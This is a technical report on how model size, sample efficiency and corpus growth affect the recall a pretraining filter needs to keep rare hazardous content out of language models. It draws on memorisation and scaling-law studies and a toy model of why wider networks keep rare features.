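# Model size, sample efficiency and the recall needed to filter rare hazardous content from pretraining data

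## What does a pretraining filter remove, and what does it leave behind?

Pretraining data filtering removes unwanted documents from a body of text before a developer trains a language model on it. Developers filter out spam and duplicate pages, among other things, but this report is about filtering for safety. A model that has never trained on text about a dangerous technique can give little help to someone who wants to carry it out. But every filter misses some documents. A large model may learn the technique from a few missed documents even if a small model would not, because large models need fewer examples to learn something and also train on more text. A filter that was good enough for one model may therefore not be good enough for a larger successor.

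### How a language model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of its training. The model goes through a very large collection of text, the corpus, and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights on the connections inside the network) to make the token that did come next more probable. The loss measures how far off the predictions were. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, so it is 0.69 if the probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if the model was certain and correct. A low average loss on medical articles means that the model predicts medical text well, which researchers often use as a stand-in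 for medical knowledge.

Language models range from millions of parameters to more than a trillion, and modern corpora reach trillions of tokens, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). To find the best use of a fixed amount of computation, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022). They concluded that whenever the number of parameters doubles, the number of tokens should double too. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters, with the same computation as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text and performed better.

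Their rule comes to about 20 tokens per parameter, and researchers call training at that ratio compute-optimal. The number is open to dispute. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12, with no trend as the computation grew. For filtering, it matters more that the ratio is constant than what it is, because under any constant ratio a model ten times larger trains on ten times as much text. Developers also exceed the ratio on purpose, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. In *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment in filtering text related to biological threats, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, or about 80 per parameter.

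If a developer trains a model on unfiltered data and then trains it to refuse dangerous requests, the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. People can still reach it with jailbreaks (prompts that get round the refusals) or, if they have a copy of the weights, with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing harmful examples from the training data can prevent this kind of fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add later, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

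### Counting what a filter catches

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000,000 documents, 100 of which are hazardous. A filter removes 98 of the hazardous documents and, by mistake, 125 harmless ones.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| Harmless documents | 125 | 999,775 | 999,900 |
| Total | 223 | 999,777 | 1,000,000 |

*Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removes, here 98 out of 100, or 98%. The *miss rate* is one minus recall, or 2%. *Precision* is the share of removed documents that are hazardous, here 98 out of 223, or 44%. *Prevalence* is the share of the unfiltered corpus that is hazardous, here one document in 10,000. The two hazardous documents that the filter misses are the *residual documents*.

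Accuracy, the share of documents a filter classifies correctly, is useless for material this rare. The filter in the table is about 99.987% accurate. A filter that removed nothing would be 99.99% accurate and would leave all 100 hazardous documents in place.

Low precision removes good text from the corpus, and with it some ability that the developer wanted the model to keep, while low recall leaves hazardous text in. Precision also depends heavily on the share of documents that are hazardous, whereas recall need not. If the million documents had included 1,000 hazardous ones instead of 100, a filter with the same error rates would have removed 980 of them along with the same 125 harmless ones. Its precision would have been 89% and its recall still 98%, but it would have left 20 hazardous documents in the corpus instead of 2.

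The figures of 98% and 44% are close to the 98.21% recall and 44.02% precision that O'Brien and colleagues measured for the first stage of their filter, a list of forbidden keywords. On another test set, which left out ordinary web pages labelled by a language model, the same list reached 58% precision, again with 98% recall. Neither precision figure is a good guide to performance on a web corpus, because more than a third of the documents in the test set that gave 44% were on the unwanted subject. Applied to the pretraining corpus, the list removed 8.42% of all documents. In the million-document example that would be 84,200 documents, of which at most 100 could be hazardous, so precision could not be higher than about 0.12%. The filter in the table is therefore unusually selective, and a developer who wants 98% recall on rare material will probably have to discard many more than 125 harmless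 documents.

### Where to set the threshold

Many filters include a classifier, a small model that gives each document a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be hazardous. The developer picks a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Lowering the threshold removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones that resemble them, so recall goes up and precision goes down.

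With invented numbers for the example, a strict threshold might remove 90 of 100 hazardous documents and 20 harmless ones, for 90% recall and 82% precision. A loose threshold might remove 99 hazardous documents and 900 harmless ones, for 99% recall and 10% precision. Going from 98% to 99% recall might remove hundreds more harmless documents, but it would also halve the number of hazardous documents left in the data, from two to one.

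O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered at two thresholds. In one version, the classifier reviewed only documents that the keyword list had flagged and removed those scoring above 0.5. This took out 2.02% of the documents in the annealing phase, a final stretch of pretraining on higher-quality text. In another version, they lowered the threshold to 0.0105, which removed 4.96%, including documents that the classifier scored as about 99% likely to be fine. They chose to over-filter to miss as few hazardous documents as possible.

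Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, started from a more balanced threshold, the one that maximises the F1 score (which combines precision and recall). They then varied the threshold so that the filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. More aggressive filtering suppressed the targeted knowledge more, but it also made the models worse in general. Rathi and Radford argue that a sufficiently large model can make up much of the general loss, because it is efficient enough to learn the wanted material from the remaining text. The same efficiency might also help it learn the unwanted material from whatever the filter missed.

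### What developers filter, and at what grain

Document filtering removes a whole document when the filter flags it. Token filtering keeps the document and either ignores the flagged words when computing the loss or replaces them with a blank marker.

Finer-grained filtering matters because unwanted material often sits inside ordinary pages. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model trained on English documents. Some of those documents contained a few words of French, and the model picked up basic French from them. A document filter set to remove French would have had to either discard many English pages or leave the French in. Counting the hazardous documents that remain can therefore understate what a filter leaves behind, if mostly harmless pages with hazardous passages were never labelled hazardous.

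The *target domain* is the knowledge a developer wants to keep out of the model, and the *retained domain* is the knowledge it wants the model to have. Many papers call these "forget" and "retain". The two are often closely related. For example, the biology a developer wants to keep out is close to the biology a medical student needs. Most experiments use a *proxy domain*, a harmless subject that stands in for hazardous knowledge. Rathi and Radford chose medicine, with general biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve, because they could not afford models large enough to show dangerous capabilities. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) followed them in *DETER*, a study of models of up to 1 billion parameters, on the grounds that even small models show measurable medical knowledge.

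Medicine is an imperfect stand-in for hazardous content because it is common. After Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of their corpus, counted in tokens, a good deal of related text remained for a model to learn from. Truly hazardous instructions may make up a tiny fraction of the web, so results about medicine, where many documents remain after filtering, may not hold when only two or twenty remain.

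Perfect recall would not guarantee that the model lacks the hazardous capability either, because recall is measured only against what the labels cover. A classifier learns to recognise documents *about* the target domain, while the developer cares about documents that *improve* the model at it. Rathi and Radford point out that the two sets differ, because some text contributes to a capability without containing any of the obvious knowledge that would lead a filter to flag it. Glarou and Jaggi similarly call filtering rules a proxy for what the model will learn from the corpus that remains.

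### Two quantities that may change with size

An *exposure* is one occurrence of a fact, passage or behaviour in the text that a model trains on. Two residual documents that describe the same procedure give the model two exposures to it, and so does one residual document that the model trains on twice. Such repeats can happen when filtering has shrunk the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, ran their filtered text for slightly more than one full pass so that those models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. *Sample efficiency* is how few exposures a model needs to reach a given level of learning. The *exposure threshold*, written n\*, is the number of exposures at which a model of a given size has learned a given item.

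Whether recall has to rise with model size depends on whether n\* falls as models grow and whether the number of residual documents rises. In experiments with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew. They allow that the trend could be U-shaped, with sufficiently large models learning a dangerous capability from the few samples the filter misses, which is the worry behind n\*.

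The worry about residual documents is that their number grows with the corpus. In the corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used, the average document had about 1,200 tokens. A million documents of that length would be the compute-optimal amount of text for a model of about 60 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A model of 600 million parameters would need ten million documents. If prevalence and recall stay the same, 1,000 of those are hazardous and 20 get past the filter, compared with 2 for the smaller model.

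A fall in n\* does not by itself mean that the filter has to improve. If the small model needs 500 exposures to learn some procedure and the large one needs only 50, the large model is ten times as sample-efficient and has ten times as many residual documents. But it still gets at most 20 exposures, so the same filter is adequate. If n\* is instead 10 for both models, the small model can't learn the procedure from its 2 exposures but the large one can from its 20, so 98% recall becomes inadequate solely because the corpus is larger.

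More residual documents do not necessarily make the filter fail, because n\* might also rise with the size of the corpus. This would happen if learning depended on an item's share of the text rather than on how many times it appears. Since 20 documents among ten million are the same share as 2 among one million, the same recall would then protect both models equally well. The residual count also need not grow in proportion to the corpus. A developer who adds mostly text that contains nothing hazardous, such as fiction, lowers the prevalence and may still end up with 2 residual documents. Even then, the filter could fail for the larger model if its n\* were 2 and the smaller model's were 3.

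All these comparisons assume that the residual documents are about the same item. If twenty documents covered twenty unrelated procedures, the model would see each one only once, and with an n\* of 10 it would learn none of them.

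## How many times must a model see something to learn it, and does the number fall with size?

The number of exposures a model needs depends on what counts as learning. Suppose a recipe for rye bread appears several times in a model's pretraining text. Given the opening lines, the model might continue the recipe word for word, which is *recitation*. It might answer a question about the oven temperature that uses none of the recipe's phrases, which is *recall*. Or it might work out how to adapt the recipe to a smaller tin, which is *use*. A model may be able to recite the recipe but not adapt it, or know the right temperature without being able to recite any of the text.

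A developer who filters hazardous text mostly wants to keep the model from using the information in it. Researchers, however, have mostly counted how many exposures a model needs to recite a text, because a program can score recitation by comparing the output with the original. There are fewer counts for recall and hardly any for use.

Any count also depends on the cut-off for calling a fact learned. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear moment at which a model has learned a fact. It therefore treats sample efficiency as a curve of the share of facts a model recalls correctly against how often it has seen them. An exposure threshold is one point on that curve, so two studies of the same model can report different values of n\* because they chose different cut-offs.

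### Repeated passes over a small corpus

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, measured how many passes through its training data a model needs to memorise most of it. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most probable next token. M is the share of tokens memorised, and T(N, τ) is the smallest number of passes after which a model with N parameters reaches M ≥ τ. For example, T(N, 0.9) is the number of passes a model with N parameters needs to correctly predict 90% of the tokens in its training data.

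The models ranged from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and the main corpus was WikiText-103, about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. T(N, 0.9) fell steadily as N grew. At τ = 0.4, size made almost no difference because every model got that far within the first few passes, so the larger models' advantage was on the harder part of the text. They kept that advantage when Tirumala and colleagues held the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) fixed. The exception was models that learn by filling in blanks instead of predicting the next token. Among these, smaller models memorised the first 60% or so faster, and larger ones overtook them after that.

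T(N, τ) is an imperfect measure of n\* for a single hazardous procedure. One problem is that M includes correct guesses as well as memorized text. Almost any model can complete "the United States of" without having memorized the page, and larger models guess better, so part of the fall in T may come from better prediction of English in general. T is also an average over a whole corpus in which the model sees every passage once per pass, whereas most web documents appear once among billions of others. A compute-optimal corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model would be 260 billion tokens, about 2,500 times the size of WikiText-103. When Tirumala and colleagues moved to a corpus of 39 billion tokens, repeated passes took too much compute, so they counted training updates instead. Larger models again needed fewer updates, but this doesn't show how many exposures they needed.

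### Data that a model cannot guess

In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) removed the guessing problem by training models on random 100-bit sequences. Earlier bits don't help predict the next one, so a model that hasn't memorised a sequence scores 50%. The researchers made 100,000 sequences and showed the sequence of rank k at a rate proportional to 1/k, so the most common one appeared about 1,000 times as often as the thousandth. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted its bits with 90% accuracy. Larger models memorised a sequence of any given rank sooner. Better knowledge of language therefore cannot be the whole reason they memorise faster.

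Rarer sequences also needed fewer presentations. The number fell with a sequence's frequency rank k, as k^−0.7 in twelve-layer models and k^−0.85 in one-layer models. With the exponent of −0.7, a sequence 100 times further down the ranking needed about a twenty-fifth as many presentations. This is because a rare sequence reaches its tenth presentation much later in training than a common one, when the model has become better at memorising anything. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation and tested it by replacing all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, then recovered faster than it had risen at the start. After the switch, the largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some sequences from a single presentation.

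The exponent was about the same at every size. In larger models, the improvement continued further down the ranking before levelling off, so they gained most on the rarest sequences.

A single presentation was enough only in the best case within a group of sequences, and the typical sequence needed more. The model also forgot its first set of sequences while it learned the second. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a real language model has to balance memorising against learning the structure of language, whereas random bits have no structure to learn. If the effect carries over to text, n\* would depend on how much training a model has already had as well as on its size. A document that the filter misses might then need fewer repetitions if it appears late in a long training run than if it appears near the start.

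### Exposure counts in a realistic corpus

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, studied repeated exposure under conditions closer to ordinary pretraining. They trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, 98% from educational web text and 2% from public-domain books. Some of the book passages, each 8,192 tokens long, appeared a set number of times, from 1 to 128, with 500 different passages at each count. After training, they gave each model the start of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. Their main score, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. An exact copy scores 1 and two unrelated passages score about 0.18.

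The 1-billion-parameter model began to recite substantial amounts of text at about 64 exposures, the 3-billion one at about 32 and the 8-billion one at about 16. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so a perplexity of 1 means that it gave every correct token a probability of 1. The scores below are for the smallest and largest models on 500-token continuations.

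| Exposures | Rouge-L, 1B | Rouge-L, 8B | Perplexity, 1B | Perplexity, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 26.0 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

After eight exposures, neither model could recite the passages, but the larger one predicted them far better than the smaller one did. If we measured learning only by recitation, we would conclude that neither model had learned anything.

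Xu and colleagues trained a second set of models with Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model is never trained to predict the complete passage. The appendix is inconsistent about which chart shows which set, but the thresholds of 64, 32 and 16 only make sense for the ordinary loss. Under Goldfish loss, the scores stayed below 0.4 even after 128 exposures.

Xu and colleagues extrapolate from the three thresholds that a model of 70 billion parameters "might memorize sequences after just 2-3 exposures". A power law through the three points gives about 4, which is close to their estimate, but the points are too coarse to settle the number. The reported exposure counts double at each step, so a threshold of 16 could be anything from just above 8 up to 16. Depending on where the true thresholds fall within these ranges, the same extrapolation gives anything from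 about 1 to about 8 exposures.

The extrapolation also assumes that the corpus stays at 83 billion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model would then train on about 1.2 tokens per parameter, far below the compute-optimal 20, and no developer would train it that way. In a compute-optimal corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the same two or three copies would be mixed with seventeen times as much other text.

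For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times each. They concluded that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a model remembers a password that appears once in a smaller corpus better than the same password in a larger one. If this holds generally, then when compute-optimal training pairs a larger model with a larger corpus, the larger model lowers n\* but the larger corpus raises it.

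Whether a model can recite a text also depends on details that have little to do with what it knows. When Xu and colleagues placed the repeated text 4,000 tokens into the training sequence, with varying text before it, neither the 1-billion-parameter nor the 8-billion-parameter model could recite it after 256 exposures. The larger model's perplexity on that text still fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so it had learned a great deal about the passages that the recitation test did not measure.

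The direction of the size effect is better supported than any of the numbers. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset paper, reviews earlier work and also reports that larger models memorise more and can do so after fewer repetitions.

### How many facts fit in a model

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, studied single facts rather than passages. They drew the facts from a table of ten million companies. Each fact consisted of a company, an attribute such as its founding date, and the attribute's value. They trained models of 20 million to 500 million parameters only on sentences stating these facts. A model's fact capacity was the largest number of facts it could be trained on and still reproduce at least 95% of them.

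Capacity grew linearly with model size. Lu and colleagues fitted a line to their small models, and it correctly predicted the capacity of one about eight times larger. By extending a similar line for Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, they estimated that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data to hold all of it.

Repetition mattered as much as size. If E is the number of passes over the data, capacity followed

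C = C\* − a·e^(−bE)

where C\* is the most the model could ever hold and a and b are constants that they fitted. Capacity levelled off at around 1,000 passes, and below about 35 the models could memorise almost nothing accurately. This number is much higher than Xu and colleagues' 16 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and several differences in the set-ups could explain it. The models were tiny, most of them started from scratch with no knowledge of language, and the test demanded 95% of a set that filled the model to its limit.

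Lu and colleagues tested each fact in the same wording they had used for training, so they measured recitation of one-line facts. Capacity is also a different quantity from n\*. Even a small model has room for the contents of a few hazardous documents, so limited capacity doesn't stop it from learning them. Capacity matters because facts compete for it. Lu and colleagues found that models favour frequent facts over rare ones, and that later facts overwrite earlier ones. A larger model has more room for rare facts.

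### Frequency, size and recall

A similar experiment with ordinary text is to train models of several sizes on the same corpus and ask them questions. *Neurograf v1* (2026) trained Romanian-first language models of five sizes on the same corpus of about 130 billion tokens. On a trivia benchmark, the 160-million-parameter model scored 35.9%, the 1.5-billion one 51.6% and the 6-billion one 65.0%, a gain of about 19.6 points for every tenfold increase in size. Nobody counted how often each answer appeared in the corpus, but every model had the same exposures, and the larger ones answered more questions correctly. Some of the gain may come from understanding the questions better.

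Size may matter mainly because larger models reach a lower loss. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) tracked when models of 70, 160 and 410 million parameters acquired the same 300 facts. Corpus statistics calculated in advance predicted when a model learned a fact to within a factor of about two. At equal loss on unseen text, rather than equal training time, the two smaller models knew almost the same number of facts, with a median gap of about two. If this held for larger models, a small model trained long enough to match a larger one's loss would know about as much, and parameter count alone would be a poor guide to n\*. A comparison of two models this small can't establish whether it does.

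*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests 1,197 facts, such as the capitals of countries, on OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. For each fact, it counts the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. The model's chance of answering correctly rose with the logarithm of that count, with a correlation of 0.93 across languages. In English, a threshold of 108 documents best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't.

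The 108-document cut-off does not show how many exposures a model needs to learn a fact. The rule "known if it appears in at least 108 documents" was right for 82% of the English facts, but the model answered about 80% of them correctly, so always predicting success would have been right almost as often. The count may also include documents that mention France and Paris without saying that one is the capital of the other. The best cut-off ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic, partly because the model can reuse names it learned from English text in languages that share the English alphabet.

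Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put size and frequency into one formula. They asked 16 open models, from 1 to 405 billion parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic checker compared each reference with library records, and the models' scores reflected both whether the works existed and whether they were relevant. The best fit was

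quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Here S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of publications, and P is the number of parameters. The formula gives sensible values only if P is in billions. It explains 60% of the variation in scores, 42% from size alone and another 18% from the topic. For the most and least common topics in the test, it predicts these scores:

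| Model size | Climate change (1.2 million works) | Preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

In the formula, a tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 and a tenfold increase in works adds 0.46. Taken literally, this means a model ten times larger would do equally well on a topic with about 1,600 times fewer works. n\* has almost certainly not fallen 1,600-fold, because S counts works on a topic, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that each new paper tends to add new facts more than it repeats old ones. The number of times any one reference appears in the training data therefore grows much more slowly than S.

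Their citation data suggest that model size has a weaker effect. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version, a threefold fall for a fiftyfold increase in size. Citations are also a rough proxy for exposures, but they are at least counted for each paper.

Rare topics remained difficult for the largest open model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. It scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rare topic, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. The study is observational, and the models differ in training data as well as size. Nobody outside the developers knows what most of them trained on. The study tests recall under a new prompt, but a reference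 is a fixed string of names and title words, so the task is still close to recitation.

### Paraphrase, spacing and forgetting

A count of the documents left after filtering weights every exposure equally, but some exposures teach a model more than others. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts about fictional companies and other fictional things. They included documents paraphrasing each fact in the pretraining text 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times, then tested recall with multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each additional document added less than the one before.

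An exposure in one language barely helped in another. In a model of 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, an exposure in the other language was worth 0.9% of one in the language of the question. At 7 billion parameters it was worth 5.9%, so it took about 17 documents in the other language to match one. The researchers traced the barrier to vocabulary. Exposures in one copy of English did not help in a second copy that differed only in its tokens. A hazardous procedure that survives the filter once in each of ten languages may therefore give a model little more than one exposure in any of them, except where the languages share many words.

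Larger models may need fewer exposures to learn a fact, but still need to see it in varied contexts. *Facts in Stats* (2025) trained models with 1, 4 and 10 layers on facts that appeared in more or less varied contexts, and tested the models on sequences unlike the training data. Deeper models learned faster, but models of every depth failed to recall the facts when the contexts were almost all the same. The models did best with highly varied contexts, though only after long training.

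The direction in which a fact is stated also matters. Lu and colleagues trained models on facts in both directions, to name a company's legal representative and to name the company given the representative. The models stored the two versions as if they were unrelated. A document that states a relation in only one direction may give a model no exposure to the reverse.

There is less evidence about spacing. Wei and colleagues inserted text at different stages of training in six 1-billion-parameter models and found that the models could forget text that didn't come up again, so they advise placing sensitive material early. Tirumala and colleagues measured how much a model retains of something it no longer sees, and found that this amount levels off above zero and is higher for larger models. Models also forget common facts. In *LMEnt* (2025), which traces a model's knowledge back to its pretraining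 data, a 1-billion-parameter model kept gaining and losing facts throughout training, with a 5.2% loss among facts with more than 1,000 occurrences and an 8% gain among those with 1 to 10. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes the effect of timing as unclear.

Hazardous documents that a filter misses are usually far apart in the training data. In the earlier example, they appear about once every 500,000 documents in a shuffled corpus, for both the smaller and the larger model. A compute-optimal increase in model size therefore adds exposures at the end of training without changing the gaps between them. Whether the extra exposures accumulate depends on how much the model forgets in each gap. Larger models forget less, and the next section explains why.

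### Use of what the text taught

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) comes closest to testing whether models can use a fact they have learned. One group of models trained repeatedly on the same sentence about a fact, in two formats. Another trained on restatements, question-and-answer pairs and implications of the fact. The models that saw repetitions did worse on questions that required applying the fact, combining it with others or reasoning about what would follow if it were different, although their answers were often roughly right. A model may therefore learn less from twenty copies of one page than from twenty pages by different writers. The experiment gives no count of the exposures that models of different sizes need.

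Other work on combining facts uses far more repetition than residual documents could supply. In the baseline experiments of *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models trained on 39.3 billion tokens in total, which is about 650 passes over 60 million different tokens. The aim was for the models to memorise the facts completely before being tested on chaining them together. This is a sensible way to study composition, but it can't show what a model does with a fact it has seen five times.

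When the corpus stays the same, a larger model needs fewer exposures to recite something. This holds for Wikipedia text, books and random bits, and across very different ways of counting. No comparable measurement exists for using what was learned. Gaber and colleagues had most of what such a measurement requires, with controlled exposures, paraphrases and models of two sizes, but they reported the relative value of two languages, not how many exposures each size needed.

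Until someone runs that experiment, a developer who uses the recitation figure of 16 exposures for an 8-billion-parameter model might overestimate n\*, because a model can learn most of what a passage contains well before it can recite it. The developer might also underestimate n\*, because a model that has seen 16 near-identical copies may recite them perfectly and still be unable to use the information in them.

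## Why do larger models keep rare material that smaller ones lose?

A model that trains on a rare document changes slightly, then trains on a great deal of unrelated text before it reaches anything similar. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that in a small model the unrelated text undoes most of the change. In a large model much of the change survives, so the next document on the subject adds to what the model has already learned. If this is right, a large model can learn some rare material that a small one would miss however long it trained.

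### Slower, or never

A small model that fails to learn something may simply need more exposures than the corpus gives it, in which case more text would solve the problem. Or it may be unable to learn the thing from any amount of text. The formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data, separates the two cases:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

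N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable, and A, B, α and β are constants. The last term is the loss due to limited data, and it shrinks towards zero as D grows. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size, and more data doesn't reduce it. A model with N parameters therefore can't reach a loss below E + A/N^α.

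To check the original fit, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read the results of 245 training runs off a published chart, and they found that the original constants did not match the data. The original team later confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The new fit, which left out five outlying runs, gave E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. These constants predict the following losses:

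| Parameters | Loss at 20 tokens per parameter | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.53 | 2.17 |
| 10 billion | 2.13 | 1.98 |
| 70 billion | 1.97 | 1.90 |

By this fit, a 1-billion-parameter model with unlimited text would still do worse than a 10-billion one trained on 200 billion tokens. The loss floors are extrapolations, since the original runs stopped at 500 billion tokens. The exponent α, which governs how quickly the floor falls with size, is fairly well established. The original fit gave 0.34, and both Besiroglu and colleagues and *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) got 0.35, although estimates of β ranged from 0.28 to 0.46.

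Loss is an average over all text, so a small model's loss floor doesn't show which text it predicts badly. It could be slightly worse than the large model on everything, or equally good on common material and much worse on rare material. Huang and colleagues built a toy model to find out which.

### Which features a narrow network keeps

The toy model trains on a mixture of common and rare tasks. Each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers, and the answer to each task consists of quantities that depend on particular combinations of them. These combinations are the task's *features*, and a feature's strength is how much of the answer depends on it. The network compresses the 1,024 numbers to N numbers, where N is its width, and a separate output layer for each task computes the answer from those N. All the tasks share the same N numbers, so their features compete for space in them.

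If task k makes up a share π_k of the training examples and its j-th feature has strength λ_kj, the feature's *utility* is

u_kj = π_k × λ_kj

The average loss is the sum of the utilities of the features that the network leaves out, so it is lowest when the network keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose task A supplies 95% of the examples and task B 5%, and in both tasks the features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on.

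| Feature | Utility in task A | Utility in task B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Second | 0.238 | 0.013 |
| Third | 0.106 | 0.006 |
| Fourth | 0.059 | 0.003 |
| Fifth | 0.038 | 0.002 |

A network of width 4 learns four features of task A and nothing about task B. It could represent B's main feature in place of A's fourth, but A's fourth reduces the loss by more. Longer training doesn't change this, because even the best possible network of width 4 represents nothing about task B. At width 5, the network also learns B's main feature, which reduces the loss by more than A's fifth.

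A feature's utility depends only on how much it reduces the average loss. A dangerous procedure that appears in a handful of documents therefore has very low utility, however much harm someone could do with it.

Huang and colleagues checked the rule by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks, with the frequency of the k-th task proportional to 1/k². Each network learned close to the set of tasks that the utilities predicted. In the simplest version, every task had a single feature, so a network should need width k to learn the k-th most common task. The results matched this, apart from small gaps at widths they had not tested. They also trained networks of six widths for a million steps instead of the usual 100,000, and these networks still had not learned the tasks they had missed at 100,000 steps. Slow learning alone therefore does not explain why narrow networks in this model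 missed tasks.

Frequency alone doesn't determine which features take priority. When Huang and colleagues made the rare tasks more complex by spreading their strength over more features, the model represented the third feature of the rarest task ahead of the weaker features of more common tasks.

### Why the trace of a rare task fades

At each step, training calculates a *gradient*, the change in the weights that would reduce the loss on the current examples most quickly, and moves the weights that way. Nearly all of the examples come from common tasks, so the common tasks do most of the pushing. But a task pushes only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. Huang and colleagues proved that the combined push of the common tasks is at most

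2√(μ₁ δ)

where μ₁ is the highest utility among the common features and δ is the total utility of the common features that the network has not yet captured. If δ falls a hundredfold, the limit on the push falls tenfold. A wide network can capture almost everything in the common tasks, after which they hardly push at all.

A narrow network cannot hold all the common features. Once it has learned the best set it can hold, training on the common tasks stops changing its weights, just as in a wider network. But when a rare example shifts the weights, training on the common tasks moves them back, which is one form of *gradient interference*.

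Huang and colleagues work through the case of a single neuron that serves one common and one rare task. The neuron ends up pointing at the common task, and a rare example tilts it by a small angle θ₀ towards the rare one. After G further steps on the common task, the remaining tilt is about

θ_G = θ₀ e^(−2ηG)

where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, 82% of the tilt is left after 100 steps, 14% after 1,000 and almost none after 5,000. The neuron can see the rare task any number of times and still never learn it, as long as the gaps are long enough. If there are two neurons, one can specialise in each task, and in the researchers' simulation the rare task then kept its place.

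The same reasoning gives an exact condition for a wider network. Put the common features in order of utility, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ and so on. A network of width N that has learned only common features holds the first N of them, and the weakest has utility μ_N. Turning the network's hold on that weakest feature by an angle θ towards a rare feature changes the loss by

(μ_N − π_r λ_r) sin²θ

where π_r λ_r is the rare feature's utility. If the weakest common feature is more useful than the rare one, the change raises the loss and training reverses it. If the rare feature is more useful, the change lowers the loss and training carries it further. The *critical width* is the smallest N at which the rare feature can hold its place:

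N_crit = min{N : μ_N ≤ π_r λ_r}

Suppose the utilities of the common features fall as 1/j², and the rare feature has strength 1 and appears in one example in 10,000, so its utility is 0.0001. At width 99, the weakest common feature has a higher utility, 1/99² or about 0.000102, so the network leaves out the rare feature. At width 100, the weakest common feature has utility 0.0001, so the critical width is 100. An equally strong feature that appeared in one example in a million would need a width of 1,000. Under this assumption, a network ten times as wide can keep material a hundred times as rare.

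How wide a model must be to keep a rare feature depends on how fast the utilities of the common features fall. If they fell as 1/j, the feature with utility 0.0001 would need a width of 10,000 instead of 100.

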